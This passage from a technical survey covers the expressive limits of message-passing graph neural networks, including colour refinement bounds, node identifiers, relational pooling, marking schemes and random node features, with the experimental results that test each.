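Taking the mean of the neighbours' vectors preserves only the proportions in which they occur, and taking the maximum preserves only which vectors occur. With constant features, the maximum therefore fails to separate nodes, as the mean did in the airport experiment. Adding each node's degree to the input largely fixes this for the mean, because multiplying the mean by the number of neighbours gives the sum.

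The upper bound in Theorem 1 holds for any feature values, but its converse requires assumptions about them. Xu and colleagues assume that the possible values are countable (they can be numbered $1,2,3,\dots$) and that neighbourhoods have bounded size. Sato points out that a multi-layer perceptron may be unable to keep infinitely many values apart, and so requires finitely many. One set of weights then works for all graphs of bounded degree, for any given number of layers. Constant features meet this requirement because nodes that all start with the same vector and have at most $d$ neighbours can take only finitely many different vectors after any fixed number of layers. For real-valued features, Jegelka reports that the aggregation needs at least as many coordinates as the largest degree.

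These results also concern expressive power, so training may not find the weights that achieve it. The recoding in Lemma 5 would not work on a computer for large neighbourhoods. With 1,000 neighbours, the tenth feature value contributes about $10^{-30}$ to a sum whose largest terms are about $10^{-3}$. Standard number formats keep at most 16 digits, so rounding would erase that contribution. Xu and colleagues left open how far apart the vectors of different colours lie in a trained network.

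### The Reddit experiments

Xu and colleagues tested their theory on two collections of Reddit threads, where the task is to identify the community each thread comes from. One has 2,000 threads in two equally large classes, and the other has 5,000 threads in five. All users had the same input feature. GIN reached 92.4% and 57.5% accuracy, while the same network with means in place of sums reached 50.0% and 20.0%, the rates expected from guessing. The readout on these datasets was also a mean, so that second network could not use the number of users in a thread either. With node degrees as input features, its accuracy rose to 71.2% and 41.3%.

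These 2018 figures for GIN are too high. Errica, Podda and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Fair Comparison of Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification* that the figures are validation accuracies, measured on the same data used to choose the training settings. Errica and colleagues repeated the experiment with separate data for choosing settings and for testing, and also trained a baseline that ignores the edges. The baseline processes each node's features separately, adds up the results and classifies the total.

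| Model | Node feature | Two classes | Five classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without edges | constant | 72.1% | 35.1% |
| GIN | constant | 87.0% | 53.8% |
| Baseline without edges | degree | 82.2% | 52.2% |
| GIN | degree | 89.9% | 56.1% |

With a constant feature, the baseline can use only the number of users, so GIN's lead of 15 and 19 points comes from the edges. The lead shrinks to 8 and 4 points once both models receive the node degrees, so much of the useful structure in these threads is information that the first round of colour refinement provides. The experiment confirms that mean aggregation fails on constant features, but it hardly tests whether finer colour classes matter in practice.

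Two other observations fit the theory. Errica and colleagues found that most architectures needed about one layer fewer when they received the degrees, just as colour refinement needs one round fewer when it starts from them. None of Xu and colleagues' networks had higher training accuracy than a classifier based on the number of nodes of each colour after each round.

### Functions that become impossible

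Each pair of graphs that colour refinement fails to distinguish rules out every function whose values on the two graphs differ. Garg, Jegelka and Jaakkola (2020), in *Generalization and Representational Limits of Graph Neural Networks*, use such pairs to show that message-passing networks cannot determine the following properties:

- the length of the shortest cycle or of the longest cycle
- the total number of cycles
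- whether two cycles share an edge
- the diameter, which is the largest distance between two nodes
- the radius, which is the smallest distance within which some node can reach all others
- whether the graph contains $k$ nodes that are all linked to one another, for any $k\ge 3$.

The carbon skeletons from the previous section illustrate most of this list. Decalin has three cycles, the shortest with 6 atoms and the longest with 10, and its two rings share an edge. In bicyclopentyl, the only two cycles have 5 atoms each and share no atoms. The diameter and radius are both 6 in decaprismane and both 5 in dodecahedrane. Comparing two separate triangles with a 6-cycle illustrates the last property for $k=3$.

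Message-passing networks often cannot count small patterns either, though this depends on the kind of count. A pair of triangles contains six paths of three nodes, and so does a 6-cycle. In the triangles, however, an edge always joins the two ends of the path. A copy of a pattern is induced if its nodes have no edges beyond those of the pattern, so the triangles contain no induced copies of the path, while the 6-cycle contains six. In *Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?*, Chen, Villar and colleagues (2020) prove that message-passing networks cannot count induced copies of any connected pattern with three or more nodes.

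Colour refinement can count ordinary copies of stars, in which one centre is linked to several other nodes, because the node degrees determine their number. For example, a node with $d$ neighbours is the centre of $d(d-1)/2$ three-node paths. According to earlier work that Chen and colleagues cite, the only other pattern that colour refinement can count in unlabelled graphs is a pair of disjoint edges.

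These limits matter in chemistry, where certain groups of atoms indicate how a molecule behaves, and in the study of social networks, where triangle counts are a standard measure. Morris and colleagues proposed networks that attach vectors to sets of two or three nodes. These networks can count triangles but need far more memory.

These results concern the worst case. A network fails on a task when graphs or nodes with different correct answers share colours, and a dataset may contain few such cases. On almost all graphs drawn uniformly at random, every node soon gets its own colour, and some choice of weights gives the right answer about triangles at every node.

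### Informative features

Theorem 1 also holds when nodes start with different features. Only the case $t=0$ changes, because two nodes now start with the same colour exactly when they have the same feature. Refinement then gives the same classes as constant features do, or smaller ones. Sometimes very little extra information is enough to separate nodes. If one triangle node in the example has a feature of its own, its two neighbours differ from the 4-cycle nodes after one layer, and a network can then identify all three triangle nodes correctly.

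Nodes can remain indistinguishable even when their features vary, if those features repeat. Garg and colleagues give the nodes of two triangles the features $b$, $c$ and $d$, once each per triangle, and write $b,c,d,b,c,d$ around a 6-cycle. In all three cycles, every node has one neighbour with each of the two features it lacks. If one graph contains all three cycles, each feature belongs to two triangle nodes and two nodes of the 6-cycle. The network gives these four nodes the same output, so when it predicts which nodes lie in a triangle, it is right on exactly six of the twelve, no better than random guessing. The same problem occurs in real molecules, where every node in a carbon skeleton has the same label.

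Useful features can also describe edges. *Edge-Girth as a Structural Edge Feature for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) starts from the same bound and gives the network, for each edge, the length of the shortest cycle through it and the number of cycles of that length. These values are 3 and 1 on the triangle and 4 and 1 on the 4-cycle, so one layer can separate the triangle's nodes from the 4-cycle's. These edge features still cannot separate nodes in the same orbit, because automorphisms preserve cycles. If every node has a different input feature, each colour class starts as a single node, and Theorem 1 no longer forces any two nodes in the graph to have the same output.

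## Giving nodes identifiers, 2019 to 2021

We can always number the nodes of a graph and give each node its number as an input feature. With these identifiers, a large enough network can compute anything a computer can. But the numbering is arbitrary, and the network's output may change when the nodes are renumbered. Much of the research between 2019 and 2021 was aimed at removing this dependence while keeping the added power.

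### A label that returns to its node

The induction behind Theorem 1 starts with equal vectors at all nodes, so its base case fails when nodes have identifiers. The triangle and separate 4-cycle show what a network gains from identifiers. The triangle's nodes are numbered 1 to 3 and the 4-cycle's nodes 4 to 7, in order around the cycle. Node $i$ starts with a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in coordinate $i$ and 0 in the other six. Each layer replaces a node's vector with the sum of its neighbours' vectors. After $t$ layers, coordinate $j$ at node $i$ is the number of $t$-step walks from $i$ to $j$, counting walks that repeat edges.

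| Layer | Node 1, coordinates 1 to 3 | Node 4, coordinates 4 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 0, 2, 0 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 3 | 0, 4, 0, 4 |

Coordinates not shown in the table are 0. After two layers, both nodes have a 2 in their own coordinate, because a walk can go to either neighbour and back. After three layers, node 1 still has a 2 there, because a walk can go round the triangle in either direction, while node 4 has a 0. A network that compares each node's vector with its identifier can therefore find all three triangle nodes. With a constant input of 1, the same layers would give both nodes the values 1, 2, 4 and 8, the sums of the coordinates in each row.

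With more general layers, a node can collect a complete description of its component, the part of the graph that it can reach along edges:

1. In the first layer, each node receives its neighbours' identifiers and stores its own edges as pairs of identifiers.
2. In every later layer, it receives its neighbours' lists of edges and merges them with its own. Two copies of one edge carry the same pair, so the node can discard duplicates.
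3. After $t$ layers, the list contains every edge with at least one end within $t-1$ steps of the node. One layer more than the diameter therefore completes it.

Without identifiers, a node cannot determine whether two reports of an edge concern the same edge or two different ones, so the second step fails. Once the list of edges is complete, the node can run any algorithm on it.

### Universal networks and their size

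Loukas (2019), in *What Graph Neural Networks Cannot Learn*, made this argument into a theorem. He showed that message passing with identifiers is equivalent to LOCAL, a standard model of distributed computing in which processors with unique identifiers exchange messages of any length in synchronous rounds. It follows that on connected graphs a message-passing network, even without a readout, can compute every function that a Turing machine can compute from the graph and its features, if four conditions hold together:

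- every node has a unique identifier
- the functions in every layer are Turing-complete, meaning that they can carry out any computation
- the number of layers is at least the diameter of the graph
- the width, which is the number of coordinates in a node's vector, has no bound.

The third condition assumes that each node starts with a list of its own edges. In a triangle, whose diameter is 1, a node that starts with only its identifier needs a second layer before its state can include the edge between its two neighbours.

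No practical network meets the second and fourth conditions, so Loukas also asked what a network of limited size cannot do. Suppose it has $d$ layers and width $w$, stores each number in about $\log n$ bits, and has no readout. For each task below, the network fails on some graphs unless its size grows at least as fast as the table shows, up to a constant factor.

| Task | Necessary growth |
|---|---|
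| Detect a cycle of a given odd length, 5 or more | $dw\sim n/\log n$ |
| Detect a cycle of a given even length, 4 or more | $dw\sim\sqrt n/\log n$ |
| Compute the diameter | $dw\sim n/\log n$ |
| Compute the diameter to within a factor of 3/2 | $dw\sim\sqrt n/\log n$ |
| Find the largest set of nodes with no edge between them, at constant width | $d\sim n^2/\log^2 n$ |

These limits come from communication complexity, the study of how much information people must exchange to complete a task. The bound for cycles of length 10 is an example. It uses a problem in which two people, Alice and Bob, each hold a $p\times p$ table of bits and want to find out whether some cell contains a 1 in both tables. A theorem shows that they must exchange a number of bits proportional to $p^2$.

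1. Alice draws $p$ nodes for the rows of her table and $p$ for the columns. For every 1 in the table, she connects the row's node to the column's node by a path of four edges. Bob does the same with his table.
2. They join each of Alice's $2p$ row and column nodes to Bob's corresponding node by one edge.
3. If a cell contains a 1 in both tables, Alice's path, Bob's path and two joining edges form a cycle of length $4+4+2=10$. Otherwise the graph contains no cycle of that length.
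4. A network that detects 10-cycles would therefore answer their question. In each layer, at most about $w\log n$ bits cross each joining edge, so $d$ layers carry on the order of $d\cdot 2p\cdot w\log n$ bits between the two halves.
5. This must be at least proportional to $p^2$, so $dw$ must grow at least like $p/\log n$. The graph has up to $4p+6p^2$ nodes, so $p$ grows like $\sqrt n$, which gives the bound in the table.

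When $p=100$, for example, 200 edges must carry information about 10,000 cells in a graph of up to 60,400 nodes. Identifiers and more powerful layers cannot help, because the argument holds even if each node can compute any function.

These bounds concern the worst graphs of each size. Loukas (2020), in *How hard is to distinguish graphs with graph neural networks?*, proved related bounds that also hold on average over certain random graphs. He measured a network's communication capacity, which is how much information it can carry between two parts of a graph, including through a state that all nodes share. With or without identifiers, this capacity must grow in proportion to $n^2$ for the network to tell all connected graphs of $n$ nodes apart, and in proportion to $n$ for it to tell all trees of $n$ nodes apart.

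In 2019, Loukas trained 240 networks with node identifiers to detect 4-cycles in graphs of 8 to 44 nodes. Small networks classified every test graph correctly when the graphs had at most 16 nodes. On larger graphs, no network exceeded 95% accuracy, and on the largest graphs, the best network stayed below 80%. The decline is consistent with the theory but cannot confirm the exact bound, because training may not have found the best weights.

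### Answers that change with the numbering

Loukas also compared four kinds of input on this task. With no features, or with node degrees, the network could not even fit the training graphs. It solved the task when every graph used the same node numbering, but failed to generalise to new graphs when the numbering changed from graph to graph. All the graphs shared one set of nodes and differed only in their edges, so under the same numbering a given number always meant the same node. This is an unusually favourable case, because two molecules or two Reddit threads have no common numbering.

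Murphy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2019), in *Relational Pooling for Graph Representations*, give a small example in which the output depends on which node gets which identifier. Four nodes have the features 6, 2, 1 and 5, and edges join nodes 1 and 4, 2 and 3, 2 and 4, and 3 and 4. One layer adds the neighbours' features to each node's own, and the readout sums the results. The total is 41 regardless of the order in which the nodes are stored. If a one-hot identifier is appended to each node's feature, the readout becomes $(41,2,3,3,4)$, where each of the last four numbers is one more than the degree of the node with that identifier. Exchanging identifiers 3 and 4 changes it to $(41,2,3,4,3)$, although the graph is the same. A classifier that weights these coordinates differently may then assign the same graph to different classes.

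The layers are still equivariant, but the graph alone does not determine the identifiers. There are $n!$ ways to assign $n$ identifiers to $n$ nodes. A network can learn to ignore the choice, but this may take many training examples. In *A Theoretical Comparison of Graph Neural Network Extensions*, Papp and Wattenhofer (2022) consider the number of examples needed unreasonably large.

### Averaging over all numberings

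Murphy and colleagues remove the dependence by averaging. If $f(A,X,\pi)$ is the output of a network when the permutation $\pi$ assigns the identifiers, relational pooling computes

$$F(A,X)=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi} f(A,X,\pi).$$

Renumbering the graph's nodes only reorders the terms in the average, so $F$ is invariant. Murphy and colleagues prove that if the features come from a finite set and $f$ is flexible enough, $F$ differs between any two non-isomorphic graphs. Because averaging makes $F$ invariant, $f$ can be even an ordinary neural network that reads the adjacency matrix as a list of numbers.

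Relational pooling cannot elect a leader on a ring, because it averages node outputs over all numberings. Suppose that $f$ gives output 1 to the node with the largest identifier and 0 to the others. Each of the $n$ nodes has the largest identifier in a fraction $1/n$ of the numberings, so every node's average output is $1/n$. Relational pooling can detect structural differences that colour refinement misses, but like every equivariant function, it gives interchangeable nodes the same output.

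The sum has too many terms to compute, since a graph with 41 nodes has about $3\times10^{49}$ numberings. Murphy and colleagues therefore draw one random numbering for each graph at each training step, and average the outputs over a few random numberings when they use the trained network. Ideally, training would reduce the error of the average output, but training on one numbering at a time reduces the average error of the separate outputs. For the usual convex measures of error, this average error is never smaller than the error of the average output, so reducing it still helps. It also pushes the network towards the right answer for each numbering separately, which is the explicit goal of later methods.

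Their test uses circulant skip-link graphs, in which $M$ nodes form a cycle and each node also links to the two nodes $R$ steps away along the cycle. Every node has four neighbours, so colour refinement keeps all nodes in one class. Graphs with different $R$ can still have different structures. With 11 nodes, for example, $R=2$ produces triangles and $R=3$ produces none. Murphy and colleagues took $M=41$ and ten values of $R$ that give ten non-isomorphic graphs, stored each graph with its nodes in 15 different orders, and trained networks to determine $R$.

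GIN with a constant input scored exactly 10.0% accuracy in every run, as Theorem 1 predicts for ten equally large classes. With relational pooling, the mean rose to 37.6%, and individual results ranged from 10.0% to 53.3%. The identifiers therefore helped, but the network remained far from the perfect score that is possible in theory. Murphy and colleagues had also reduced the identifiers to ten different values, each shared by four or five nodes, because this made learning easier. At test time they averaged over five numberings.

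They also tried identifiers on three molecule datasets. The network's score for predicting activity against HIV rose from 0.812 to 0.832, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the other two scores changed by less than 0.01. Atoms already carry informative features, so identifiers add less information.

Averaging over small sets of $k$ nodes instead of the whole graph shortens the sum to $n!/(n-k)!$ terms, but it misses differences that appear only in larger sets. Jegelka describes a local variant that applies relational pooling to each node's surroundings and combines the results.

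### Colouring only the nodes that look alike

The sum also has fewer terms when features already separate some nodes. Formic acid has one carbon, two hydrogen and two oxygen atoms, so identifiers only have to separate the two hydrogens from each other and the two oxygens from each other. This leaves $1!\cdot2!\cdot2!=4$ numberings instead of $5!=120$.

Dasoulas, Dos Santos and colleagues (2019), in *Coloring graph neural networks for node disambiguation*, built their method CLIP on this idea. It works in three steps:

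1. Group the nodes by feature, and within each group give every node a different colour at random. These colours are extra input features and have nothing to do with the colours of colour refinement.
2. Run the same message-passing network on several such colourings of the graph.
3. Add up the node vectors for each colouring, and take the largest value of each coordinate over all colourings.

If CLIP uses every possible colouring, its output is invariant, and Dasoulas and colleagues prove that it is universal with a single layer. One layer is enough because feature and colour together identify each node, so each node's vector can encode its edges and the readout can reconstruct the whole graph. If CLIP uses one random colouring, its output is random, but its average over colourings is still universal.

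With constant features, all nodes form one group and the number of colourings is again $n!$, so Dasoulas and colleagues sampled up to 16 colourings. They tested whether CLIP could recognise connected graphs, triangle-free graphs and bipartite graphs (whose nodes split into two groups with edges only between the groups). They also repeated the skip-link test. The table gives the accuracies in per cent.

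| Task | No colours | 1 colouring | 16 colourings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected or not | 56.5 | 73.3 | 99.7 |
| Bipartite or not | 55.4 | 63.3 | 99.2 |
| Triangle-free or not | 59.6 | 63.5 | 94.2 |
| Skip length, ten classes | 10.0 | 61.9 | 90.8 |

CLIP needed no more than 16 of the $3\times10^{49}$ possible colourings on these graphs. It beat relational pooling on skip lengths, but it also takes a maximum instead of an average, uses different layers and gives all 41 nodes distinct colours, and the comparison does not show which of these differences matters. On five standard datasets of molecules, proteins and social networks, the colours made little difference. They added 3.9 points on one small set of molecules and at most 2 points on the others, less than the typical variation between test splits.

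Dasoulas and colleagues doubt that any method can avoid long sums altogether, because a universal network that ran in polynomial time on every graph would solve graph isomorphism in polynomial time. No algorithm known when they wrote could do that.

### Identifiers that stay equivariant

The table of walk counts suggests a way to use identifiers without averaging. Swapping the identifiers of two nodes only reorders the numbers in each node's vector. After two layers, a triangle node's vector always has one 2, two 1s and four 0s, and a 4-cycle node's vector has two 2s and five 0s. The sum of the squares is therefore 6 for a triangle node and 8 for a 4-cycle node under all $7!$ numberings.

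Vignac, Loukas and Frossard (2020), in *Building powerful and equivariant graph neural networks with structural message-passing*, generalise this. Each node $i$ keeps a matrix with one row for every node of the graph, and row $j$ holds what node $i$ has received about node $j$. At the start, row $i$ contains a 1 and the node's own features, and the other rows are empty. In each layer, every node sends its whole matrix to its neighbours. Each layer treats all rows alike, apart from the node's own row, so changing the identifiers only reorders the rows. At the end, a function that ignores row order reduces each matrix to one vector.

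Vignac and colleagues prove that the output is the same for every assignment of one-hot identifiers. They also prove that, for connected graphs of bounded diameter and degree, a network of this kind with one more layer than the diameter can give each node an output from which the whole graph can be recovered. Such networks can therefore compute every equivariant function on these graphs. The proof does not give a method for building the layers, so practical versions may not be able to compute all of these functions.

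This takes much more memory, since a graph of 10,000 nodes needs 100 million rows instead of 10,000 vectors. Two nodes can share an identifier if they are far enough apart that no node receives messages from both, but deeper networks allow less sharing.

In the experiments, the networks had to detect cycles of 4, 6 or 8 nodes after training on 10,000 graphs. Structural message passing reached at least 99.9% accuracy for every cycle length and graph size, while GIN with random identifiers ranged from 88.3% to 99.0%. Equivariance also reduced the need for data. With 500 training graphs of 56 nodes each, structural message passing detected 6-cycles with 97.4% accuracy, compared with 70.8% for GIN with random identifiers. On graphs larger than those in training, structural message passing was more accurate than GIN without identifiers on 4-cycles (99.8% against 81.1%) but less accurate on 8-cycles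 (79.5% against 88.8%).

### Marking one node at a time

Many tasks do not require an identifier at every node. A network can detect whether node 1 lies in a triangle using only coordinate 1 of the vectors in the walk table. This coordinate starts as 1 at node 1 and 0 at every other node, so a single mark on node 1 is enough to supply it.

*Identity-aware Graph Neural Networks* (You, Gomes-Selman and colleagues, 2021) computes each node's vector in a separate run. The method takes the part of the graph within $K$ steps of the node, marks that node, and runs $K$ layers that apply separate weights to messages from it. Every node is marked in its own run, so the method involves no arbitrary choice and is equivariant.

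You and colleagues prove that such a network can count the walks of each length up to $K$ that start and end at the marked node. These counts determine the clustering coefficient, the share of pairs of a node's neighbours that are linked to each other. If $c_2$ and $c_3$ are the numbers of returning walks of two and three steps, it equals

$$\frac{c_3}{c_2\,(c_2-1)}.$$

This gives $2/(2\cdot1)=1$ in the triangle and 0 in the 4-cycle. Ordinary one-hot identifiers also let a network fit these values, but You and colleagues object that the network then memorises each numbered node's coefficient and cannot apply what it has learned to a new graph.

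Returning walks also separate many regular graphs. Among 100 random graphs with 64 nodes of degree 4, walks of up to three steps distinguished 11% of the graphs from all the others, and walks of up to six steps distinguished every graph. When You and colleagues trained graph neural networks to sort the nodes of artificial graphs into ten classes by clustering coefficient, marking raised the best accuracy from 69.3% to 98.5%. On Cora, a citation network whose nodes have more than 1,000 features each, marking raised accuracy by one percentage point. Running the network separately for every node took 31.1 milliseconds per training batch, compared with 8.9 for the ordinary version.

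### Predicting links between nodes

Marks matter most for predictions about pairs of nodes. In link prediction, a graph neural network estimates whether a link exists or will form between two nodes, for example to suggest friends in a social network. The common approach computes a vector for each node and passes the two vectors to a classifier.

This can fail on a 6-cycle with constant features, where all six nodes have the same vector. If the nodes are numbered 1 to 6 in order, nodes 1 and 2 are adjacent and nodes 1 and 4 are opposite each other. The classifier receives the same input for both pairs, so it cannot tell them apart.

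A stronger network would not help here, because all six nodes lie in one orbit and every equivariant function gives them the same vector. The adjacent pair and the opposite pair still differ, because no automorphism maps one to the other. A method that computes the two nodes' vectors separately loses this difference.

Node 1 now has the input 1, the other nodes have 0, and each layer adds the neighbours' numbers to each node's own number.

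| Layer | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Node 5 | Node 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

After one layer, node 2 has the value 1 and node 4 has the value 0, which separates the adjacent pair from the opposite pair. A node at distance d from node 1 first has a positive value in layer d. Nodes 2 and 6 still have the same value in every layer, as they should, because a reflection that leaves node 1 in place swaps them.

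Jiaxuan You and colleagues use this method for pairs, marking one endpoint and reading the vector of the other. The mark can't affect that vector if the two nodes are more than $K$ steps apart, so they use deeper networks for these tasks. When they classified pairs by distance on four datasets, the best accuracy was between 55% and 72% without marks and 100% on every dataset with them. They also predicted links in two protein datasets, scoring each model by the probability that it ranks a true link above a pair without one. Marking raised the best score from 0.65 to 0.85 on one dataset and from 0.67 to 0.89 on the other.

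In *Labeling Trick* (2020), Zhang and colleagues gave a general account of why this works. They label the nodes in question to distinguish them from all the others, in a way that doesn't depend on how the nodes are numbered, before running the network. *Improving Graph Neural Networks on Multi-node Tasks with the Labeling Trick* (2023) restates the central fact that two sets of nodes correspond under an isomorphism of their graphs exactly when the two labelled graphs are isomorphic. If the network can separate any two nodes that no isomorphism matches, combining its vectors for the labelled nodes also separates any two pairs that no isomorphism matches.

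Message-passing networks do not meet that condition, because marks only give colour refinement a finer initial colouring. Marking more nodes helps further. Papp and Wattenhofer study networks that run once for every choice of up to $k$ marked nodes and combine the results. They show that marking nodes is strictly more powerful than deleting them, as earlier methods did, because deletion hides whether two of the chosen nodes were linked. However, the number of runs grows quickly with $k$. A graph of 1,000 nodes has 1,000 choices of one node, 499,500 of two and about 166 million of three.

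No fixed number of marked nodes is enough to distinguish all non-isomorphic graphs. Any two graphs that colour refinement separates with $k$ marked nodes are also separated by $(k+1)$-WL, because it can hold the marked nodes in the first $k$ places of its tuples and refine the last place. For every $k$, Cai, Fürer and Immerman constructed a pair of graphs that $(k+1)$-WL cannot separate, so $k$ marks cannot separate them either. A network with a full set of identifiers distinguishes these pairs if it has enough layers and width.

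## Giving nodes random features, 2020 to 2026

Unlike node identifiers, which must be unique within a graph, random features need no coordination between nodes. The program draws a random value $r_v$ independently for each node $v$ and appends it to the node's input vector, so a constant input of $1$ becomes $(1,r_v)$. It draws new values for each run, both in training and in later use, so no value stays attached to a node.

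Sato, Yamada and Kashima (2020) proved in *Random Features Strengthen Graph Neural Networks* that giving nodes random features lets a message-passing network recognise local patterns in graphs of any size. Abboud, Ceylan and colleagues (2020) proved in *The Surprising Power of Graph Neural Networks with Random Node Initialization* that random features also let networks approximate every invariant function on graphs up to a fixed size.

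Independent draws also make it easy to combine graphs. If two graphs of $N$ nodes both use the identifiers 1 to $N$, every identifier occurs twice in the combined graph. Gonon, Meyer-Brandis and Weber (2026) point out in *Universality and Approximation Rates of Graph Neural Networks with Random Features* that $2N$ random values can be used equally well for two graphs of $N$ nodes or one graph of $2N$ nodes.

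### How often two nodes draw the same value

The price of independence is that two nodes may draw the same value. If there are $m$ equally likely values, any two given nodes agree with probability $1/m$. A graph of $n$ nodes has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and the probability that at least one pair agrees is at most the sum over all pairs:

$$\Pr(\text{some two nodes share a value})\ \le\ \frac{n(n-1)}{2m}.$$

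For 7 nodes and 1,000 values, the bound is $21/1000$, or 2.1%. Doubling the number of nodes roughly quadruples it. To keep the bound at 1%, a graph of 1,000 nodes needs about 50 million possible values, or 26 random bits per node, and a graph of a million nodes needs 46 bits per node.

Programs often draw from a continuous distribution instead, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. In theory, two such values never coincide, but a network with given weights cannot use arbitrarily small differences, so values very close together cause the same problem as equal ones. Gonon and colleagues therefore divide the interval into $M$ equal parts and count two nodes as different only if their values fall into different parts. The calculation is then the same as before, with $M$ in place of $m$.

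### A value that returns after three steps

The earlier example of a triangle and a separate 4-cycle also shows what random values add. Each node now gets a random value from 0 to 999. Every node has two neighbours, so eight three-step walks start at each node. After three layers, a node's vector can contain the values at the ends of all eight walks. The table shows these values for one triangle node and one 4-cycle node in two separate draws.

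| Node | Draw | Own value | Values at the ends of the eight walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | first | 412 | 412 twice, 87 three times, 903 three times |
| 4-cycle | first | 655 | 230 four times, 771 four times |
| Triangle | second | 56 | 56 twice, 340 three times, 729 three times |
| 4-cycle | second | 981 | 118 four times, 467 four times |

As with identifiers, only the triangle node gets its own value back after three steps, because a three-step walk in the 4-cycle always ends at a neighbour. The second draw changes every number in the table but not this pattern, so the network has to learn how the values relate to each other and ignore the values themselves.

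Sato and colleagues describe the relation geometrically. Suppose the node's vector has 15 coordinates: its own value, the two values one step away, the four values two steps away and the eight values three steps away. Unless two values agree by accident, the node lies in a triangle exactly when the first coordinate equals one of the last eight. Each of these eight possible equalities defines a hyperplane in 15-dimensional space. New random draws change a triangle node's vector, but it always stays on one of these hyperplanes.

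An accidental match can cause a false alarm. The 4-cycle node in the first draw would look like a triangle node if one of its two neighbours had also drawn 655, which has a probability of about 0.2%. A match with any of the other four nodes would not affect this test.

### Local patterns in graphs of any size

Because only nearby matches matter, the number of possible values need not grow with the graph. The main theorem of Sato and colleagues depends on this. Fix a radius $L$, a maximum degree $\Delta$ and a collection of local patterns, such as all surroundings in which the central node lies in a triangle. If no single random value is too likely, there are weights for a GIN such that, with high probability, a node's output is

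- above 0.5 if its surroundings within $L$ steps match a pattern in the collection
- below 0.5 if they do not.

The same weights work on connected graphs of every size, as long as no node has more than $\Delta$ neighbours and any input node features come from a finite set.

The proof resembles the merging of edge lists with identifiers. When all random values near a node are distinct, merging the nodes of its computation tree that have equal values recovers the graph around it.

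The limit on degrees keeps the number of nearby nodes small. With at most three neighbours per node, at most $1+3+6=10$ nodes lie within two steps of a given node. These form 45 pairs, so if each node draws from 900 equally likely values, the chance that at least two of them match is below 5%, regardless of the graph's size. If degrees can reach 500, up to 250,001 nodes lie within two steps, and the same guarantee requires about 625 billion values. Molecules satisfy the assumption with a small $\Delta$, but a Reddit thread in which hundreds of users answer one person does not.

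The guarantee holds for each node separately. If every node has a 5% chance of error, a graph of a million nodes has an average of 50,000 wrong outputs per run.

### Choosing among interchangeable nodes

Random values can also break ties, for example when the task is to find a small dominating set, which is a set of nodes such that every other node has a neighbour in it. In a complete graph of four nodes, any single node is a dominating set. A network with identical inputs must select all four nodes or none, and selecting none does not solve the task.

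The approximation ratio of a method is the largest factor by which its solution can exceed the smallest possible one. Each node covers only itself and at most $\Delta$ neighbours, so every dominating set contains at least $n/(\Delta+1)$ nodes, and selecting all $n$ nodes has a ratio of at most $\Delta+1$. In the complete graph of four nodes, $\Delta=3$ and one node is enough, so selecting all four gives a ratio of 4. Without randomness or other additional input, message-passing networks cannot guarantee a ratio below $\Delta+1$.

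With random features, Sato and colleagues prove that a GIN can imitate the following algorithm:

1. Draw a random value for every node.
2. Select every node that shares its value with another node within two steps.
3. Repeatedly select the node that covers the most uncovered nodes, and break ties by the random values. Stop when every node is covered.

The third step is a standard greedy algorithm with ratio $H(\Delta+1)=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{\Delta+1}$. The second step adds at most any chosen $\varepsilon>0$ to this ratio, provided there are enough possible values. For $\Delta=3$, the ratio is about 2.08 instead of 4.

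The greedy algorithm selects nodes one at a time, but a network with a large enough fixed number of layers can work out the algorithm's choice for all but a small fraction of them. Whether the algorithm selects a node depends only on earlier selections within two steps of it, which depend on still earlier selections nearby. Because the algorithm breaks ties at random, these chains of dependence are usually short, and their typical length does not grow with the graph. The network also selects every node whose outcome it cannot work out, so the result is always a dominating set.

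The task here is to find a large matching, which is a set of edges in which no two share a node. On a cycle with identical inputs, a network must treat all edges alike. Selecting every edge does not give a matching, so the network can only select none, and no finite approximation ratio holds. The randomised method starts with no edges and improves the matching along augmenting paths. Such a path begins and ends at unmatched nodes, and its edges alternate between unselected and selected. Swapping the selected and unselected edges on the path adds one edge to the matching. When several paths overlap, the random values determine which one is used first. The proof uses paths of up to 20 edges to get at least 91% of the largest possible number of edges.

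The table compares these ratios with those of an earlier method by the same authors and those of the best polynomial-time algorithm they cite. The earlier method numbers the links at each node and adds a precomputed two-colouring in which every node has a neighbour of the other colour.

| Task | Identical inputs | Link numbers and two-colouring | Random features | Polynomial-time algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
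| Dominating set, $\Delta=3$ | 4 | 2 | $2.08+\varepsilon$ | 1.58 |
| Dominating set, $\Delta=100$ | 101 | 50.5 | $5.20+\varepsilon$ | 4.70 |
| Matching, $\Delta=3$ | no finite ratio | 2 | $1+\varepsilon$ | 1 |
| Matching, $\Delta=100$ | no finite ratio | 50.5 | $1+\varepsilon$ | 1 |

For dominating sets, the two-colouring gives a slightly better guarantee than random features at $\Delta=3$, but random features give a better one at larger degrees because $H(\Delta+1)$ grows only logarithmically.

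### Training on small graphs and testing on larger ones

Sato and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 random 20-node graphs in which every node had three neighbours. They tested the networks on new graphs with 20 or 100 nodes. The scores below are the probability that the network ranks a positive node above a negative one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Task | GIN, both sizes | With random features, 20 nodes | With random features, 100 nodes |
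|---|---|---|---|
| Does the node lie in a triangle? | 0.500 | 0.908 | 0.926 |
| What is its clustering coefficient? | 0.500 | 0.811 | 0.852 |
| Does the greedy algorithm select it? | 0.500 | 0.807 | 0.810 |

The random features had only 100 possible values, from 0 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01. At least two of 20 nodes therefore share a value in 87% of draws, and among 100 nodes a match is practically certain. The scores were still no lower on the larger graphs, as one would expect if only matches between nearby nodes matter. Such matches may explain part of the gap to a perfect score. In these graphs, three-step walks from a node can end at up to 15 other nodes, and the chance that at least one of 15 nodes has the same value as the starting node is 14%.

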